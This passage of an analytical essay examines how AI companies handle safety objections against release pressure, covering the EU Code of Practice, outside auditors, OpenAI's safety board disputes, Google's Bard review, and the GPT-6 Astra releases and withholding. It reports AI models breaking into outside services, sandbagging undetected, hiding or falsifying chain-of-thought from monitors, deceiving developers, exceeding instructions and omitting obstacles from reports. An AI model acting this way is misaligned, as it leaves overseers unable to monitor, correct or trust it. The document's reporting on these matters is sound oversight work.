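The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the Code must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must justify accepting the risks, give the conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed. OpenAI's promise of a documented justification closely follows this text. A written justification can restrain someone only if it has an expert and possibly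 unfriendly reader, and the AI Office can be that reader. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, a much more serious threat than California's.

The Code still requires companies only to justify their decisions, so a company can comply by writing a persuasive report after its leaders have made up their minds. It also doesn't cover all companies equally, since Meta refused to sign it in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

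### Who the outside auditors answer to

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, AI companies agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were to have both in place by 31 December. Schuett would probably welcome this, but how much the auditors can restrain a chief executive will depend on what they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

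When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it received generous access, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without some of the usual restrictions. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could allow for it. A company can have legitimate reasons to remove secrets from such a report, but it could use the same right of approval to remove an embarrassing disagreement.

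Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to keep Altman's promise. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR, and wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

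The letter gives one side of a dispute. The three describe disagreements about contact with outside organisations and access to an executive's email, and do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a release. But a dismissal can frighten former colleagues whatever its cause, particularly if they don't know which conduct broke the rules. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules about working with outside safety organisations, which would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff.

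OpenAI went ahead with embedded assessments in November. An evaluator inside the company is more likely to hear about a disputed decision before the release, when a warning can still change it. But the evaluator can restrain the chief executive only if the evaluator is free to report an override directly to the board committee or a regulator, without first asking the company's lawyers.

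## What happened when safety objections met AI release dates

Since 2022, OpenAI has had a committee to review its models before release, although the committee's name and rules have changed. Outsiders know about its disputes mostly from leaks, sworn testimony and the company's own statements, so the record is much less complete than NASA's.

### OpenAI's first safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to check new models for serious risks before release. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that part of it had and that the board had not reviewed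 the test beforehand.

The rule required approval for the test, but Microsoft could start without it. Nobody seems to have objected in advance, probably because the people who would have objected didn't know about the test. OpenAI's directors learned of it by accident when, according to Keach Hagey's reporting in the Wall Street Journal, an employee told one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Kokotajlo said that when the safety board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

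Hagey also reported that Sam Altman told the directors that winter that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The written record let Toner check Altman's statement, but she had to think to ask for it.

In May 2026, jurors heard sworn testimony about another dispute, from 2023. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable mission. In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The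 New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". It is less certain whether the board reviewed the model. AI Directory, a secondary source, says Murati made sure it did anyway, but Harrison Dupré's report doesn't say. If AI Directory is right, OpenAI followed the rule because Murati doubted her chief executive and was senior enough to question the company's top lawyer, whereas a junior engineer would probably have taken Altman's word.

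Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers, and Murati told the court that her criticism of him was "completely management related", according to a court report carried by techyes (2026). Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and rejected the evidence that portrayed him as dishonest, but Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report no specific answer from him about the safety board.

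The exemption from review, a kind of waiver, apparently existed only in conversation. If OpenAI had required the lawyer to put any exemption in writing, Altman's word would not have been enough to establish one, and neither he nor Murati could later have disputed what the lawyer had decided.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman. They had no single reason. Toner, one of the directors, testified about a pattern of problems with his honesty and his resistance to oversight. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for whatever worried the board. Staff and Microsoft protested, and he returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board, but signed the letter asking for his return because he feared the company would otherwise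 collapse. Toner and another director who had voted to fire Altman lost their seats.

OpenAI later assigned release reviews to the Safety Advisory Group. In a May 2024 statement, the company said the group was already conducting reviews and making recommendations before deployment. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited that statement in a letter to Altman.

### The edited report on Bard

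Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT took it by surprise. Google had a group called Responsible Innovation that reviewed AI products against the company's published principles. In April, The New York Times reported that two of the reviewers had recommended blocking the release because Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

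Gennai told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to go ahead. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks that the reviewers had left out. She told Bloomberg that she then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited launch with disclaimers and extra safeguards.

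By both accounts, Gennai changed the document before it reached the decision-makers. If she was right about the rules, Google wanted its specialists to list the dangers but not give their conclusion. Senior leaders could then have read a thorough list of dangers without learning that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Kilminster's fax before the Challenger launch left out the same kind of information. NASA's joint memos, which both sides approve, avoid this omission, and Google could have adopted them without giving reviewers the power to block Bard.

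The reviewers may have been too cautious, since Bard's mistakes embarrassed Google but caused no known disaster. The word "experiment" is more worrying, because a company that wants to move quickly doesn't need to override a safety review if it can classify the release as something that needs less review. Microsoft had called its use of GPT-4 in India a test, and someone at OpenAI apparently considered GPT-4 Turbo exempt from review.

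### An update that testers found slightly off

OpenAI faced this problem again on 25 April 2025, when it released what it considered a routine update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The chatbot began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May, explains the decision to release the update and is unusually frank for a company's account of its own mistake.

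Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests and tried the update on a small share of users, and both results looked good. A few expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had no measurements to support their concern. The company went with the favourable data and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

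Boisjoly had the same difficulty when someone asked him for figures on cold O-rings. But the data against the objection were even weaker in OpenAI's case, because the user tests showed only that people liked the update, and people tend to like flattery. The New York Times later reported that users who got the new version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. In terms of the earlier inequality, the tests gave OpenAI's managers a good estimate of *G* but almost no information about *p*.

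OpenAI then changed its rules, promising to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the user data looked good. Testers no longer need a measurement before managers have to take their concerns seriously, but they still have no veto, because OpenAI decides whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch.

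The episode also shows why a software company may be more willing than NASA to risk a release. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update within days, although that didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. Being able to withdraw a release is much less useful when the model can break into other people's computers.

### The summer of Astra

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet, and let them resume one at a time under tighter controls. Astra, its next flagship, was not involved in the breach, but on the night of 6 August, staff concluded from its test results that they could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI announced this the next day in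 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

The precautions took time and also cost money. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, customers would not directly pay for the monitoring.

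On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had kept on hold. On 1 September it confirmed Astra's Critical rating and, in the same announcement, declared the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced its suspicions.

In tests by experts, Astra built a chain of attacks that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. OpenAI based its confidence in the safeguards largely on comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters had to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve. In a simulation of the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

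OpenAI also limited the release. Selected organisations got Astra first, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says early access would let businesses fix their vulnerabilities, but also describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

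No internal objection to this release has become public, but the written record is more candid than most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Researchers often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected. OpenAI relied on this monitoring as a second line of defence, so it accepted a weaker one on the grounds that Astra would need it less often.

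Outside test results soon cast doubt on those grounds. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had stated were real. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Both sets of results may be accurate, because they come from different tests, but OpenAI had based its written justification mainly on its own results.

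OpenAI's older rules might not have changed the outcome. Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could still have released Astra by concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium" or lower.

### One model withheld and its successor released

On the day of the British report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.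 OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially in tasks done without human help. It is not publicly known who made the decision or whether any executive argued for releasing the model anyway. The safety review prevailed, but it may have faced little resistance.

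OpenAI also gave up less than the headlines suggested. It went without one improved version of a product it was already selling, at least for a while. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. It later released other models in the 6.1 family, and on 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra. *G* would have been much larger if OpenAI had had no other new model to sell.

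The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 Astra would have. It cost customers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher on a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI may have lost some customers because of the halt, but it kept its place in the market.

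OpenAI changed this model before its release in response to outside testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received access on 26 October and reported back four days later. With some of OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. This gives the restraint view some support, since SecureBio had no power to block the release. The support is limited because versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, and OpenAI could fix the weakness without a long delay.

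Other weaknesses remained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of OpenAI's safety report, quotes the report's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in its own section, "Blocker Deception". The fault resembles one of those for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

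| Model | OpenAI's comparison with an earlier model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits; harder to monitor | Released 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its task and reporting its actions | Withheld 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests; omits obstacles more often; better at evading monitoring in some tests | Released 17 November |

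The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI disclosed it. But OpenAI's method of comparison is itself a concern, because each model passes if it is roughly as well behaved as the last one released, and then becomes the standard for the next. Vaughan described how NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring erosion in the same way. Mowshowitz also objects that as models become more capable and better at recognising tests, an unchanged score probably means that safety is getting worse.

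### Rules, incidents or scrutiny

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both rated Critical, so that rating alone cannot explain why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The written rules did provide grounds for the decision. OpenAI required Critical models to have protection against their own unauthorised actions as well as against misuse, and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions undermines that protection. The promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update also covers deception. But neither rule has a public limit on how much deception is acceptable, so OpenAI's managers had to decide what Jain's "bar" meant.

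The summer's security incidents seem to have raised that bar. OpenAI said it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face breach. The incidents also explain the timing of the earlier research restrictions better than the framework does, since OpenAI imposed the first of them immediately after the breach, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. The rating then led to further controls on Astra. A model that goes beyond its task without checking back must have looked more dangerous to managers who had just seen models break into five companies' services.

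Outside scrutiny is harder to separate from the incidents, because the incidents caused much of it. OpenAI's agents had got into Australian government medical data, and the company was being criticized for waiting weeks to tell officials. Press coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra can't have caused the halt, because OpenAI decided on it before the Wall Street Journal published its story. But OpenAI's managers knew that the British institute tested the company's models and published the results. If they expected outsiders to discover the deception anyway, releasing the model would have carried a larger *L*.

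The most plausible explanation combines all three. OpenAI's tests singled out this model, the recent incidents made managers take the results seriously, and scrutiny made it riskier to ignore them. The written rules were probably necessary, but only in that they required the test that produced the bad result. A better test of the rules would be a model with the same faults, ready for release after a year with few incidents and little scrutiny, when OpenAI had nothing else new to sell.

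The halt is also relevant to the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The Financial Times reported that the company had divided the team's work among senior staff in other teams only weeks after the breach, and had described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It told The Next Web that the people leading work on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Neither side disputes the division of work by subject, as Constantin points out. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own report.

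Jain explained the GPT-6.1 Astra halt to the public two months later, so the reorganisation had not made OpenAI's safety staff powerless. Constantin's main worry was that no single team now had a complete view. The withheld model shows why that matters, because the faults OpenAI caught this time were deception and overreach, which don't belong to any one of the three subjects.

### Delays at Anthropic

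Anthropic has also held models back, sometimes without a rule requiring it. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had not yet written its Responsible Scaling Policy, and nobody outside the company was pressing it to wait. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became far better known, so the delay may have been very expensive. Leaders who want to be cautious evidently don't need a written procedure, but this case doesn't show what would restrain leaders who want to go ahead.

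In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, and Semafor compared OpenAI's limited release of Astra to that decision. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work, even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. As with OpenAI's delays, the company judged its own model and announced its own restraint. Outsiders can therefore count the models these companies held back, but not the safety objections they rejected.

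### What employees fear

Some of those objections may concern unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers said that these models were getting better at cheating on their training tasks, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

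Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. They were also describing what they expected to happen rather than an override that had already happened. But their fear matters even if it is mistaken, because people who expect to be overruled are less likely to file a formal objection.

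OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and gave the delayed training as an example. In Mills's account, both companies described their willingness to wait, but neither explained what happens when a safety team wants to wait and the chief executive doesn't.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would reduce the pressure of release dates, but it would also remove the releases that trigger many of the companies' safety reviews. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that hacked Hugging Face were internal. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and a model that never goes on sale would need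 at least that check.
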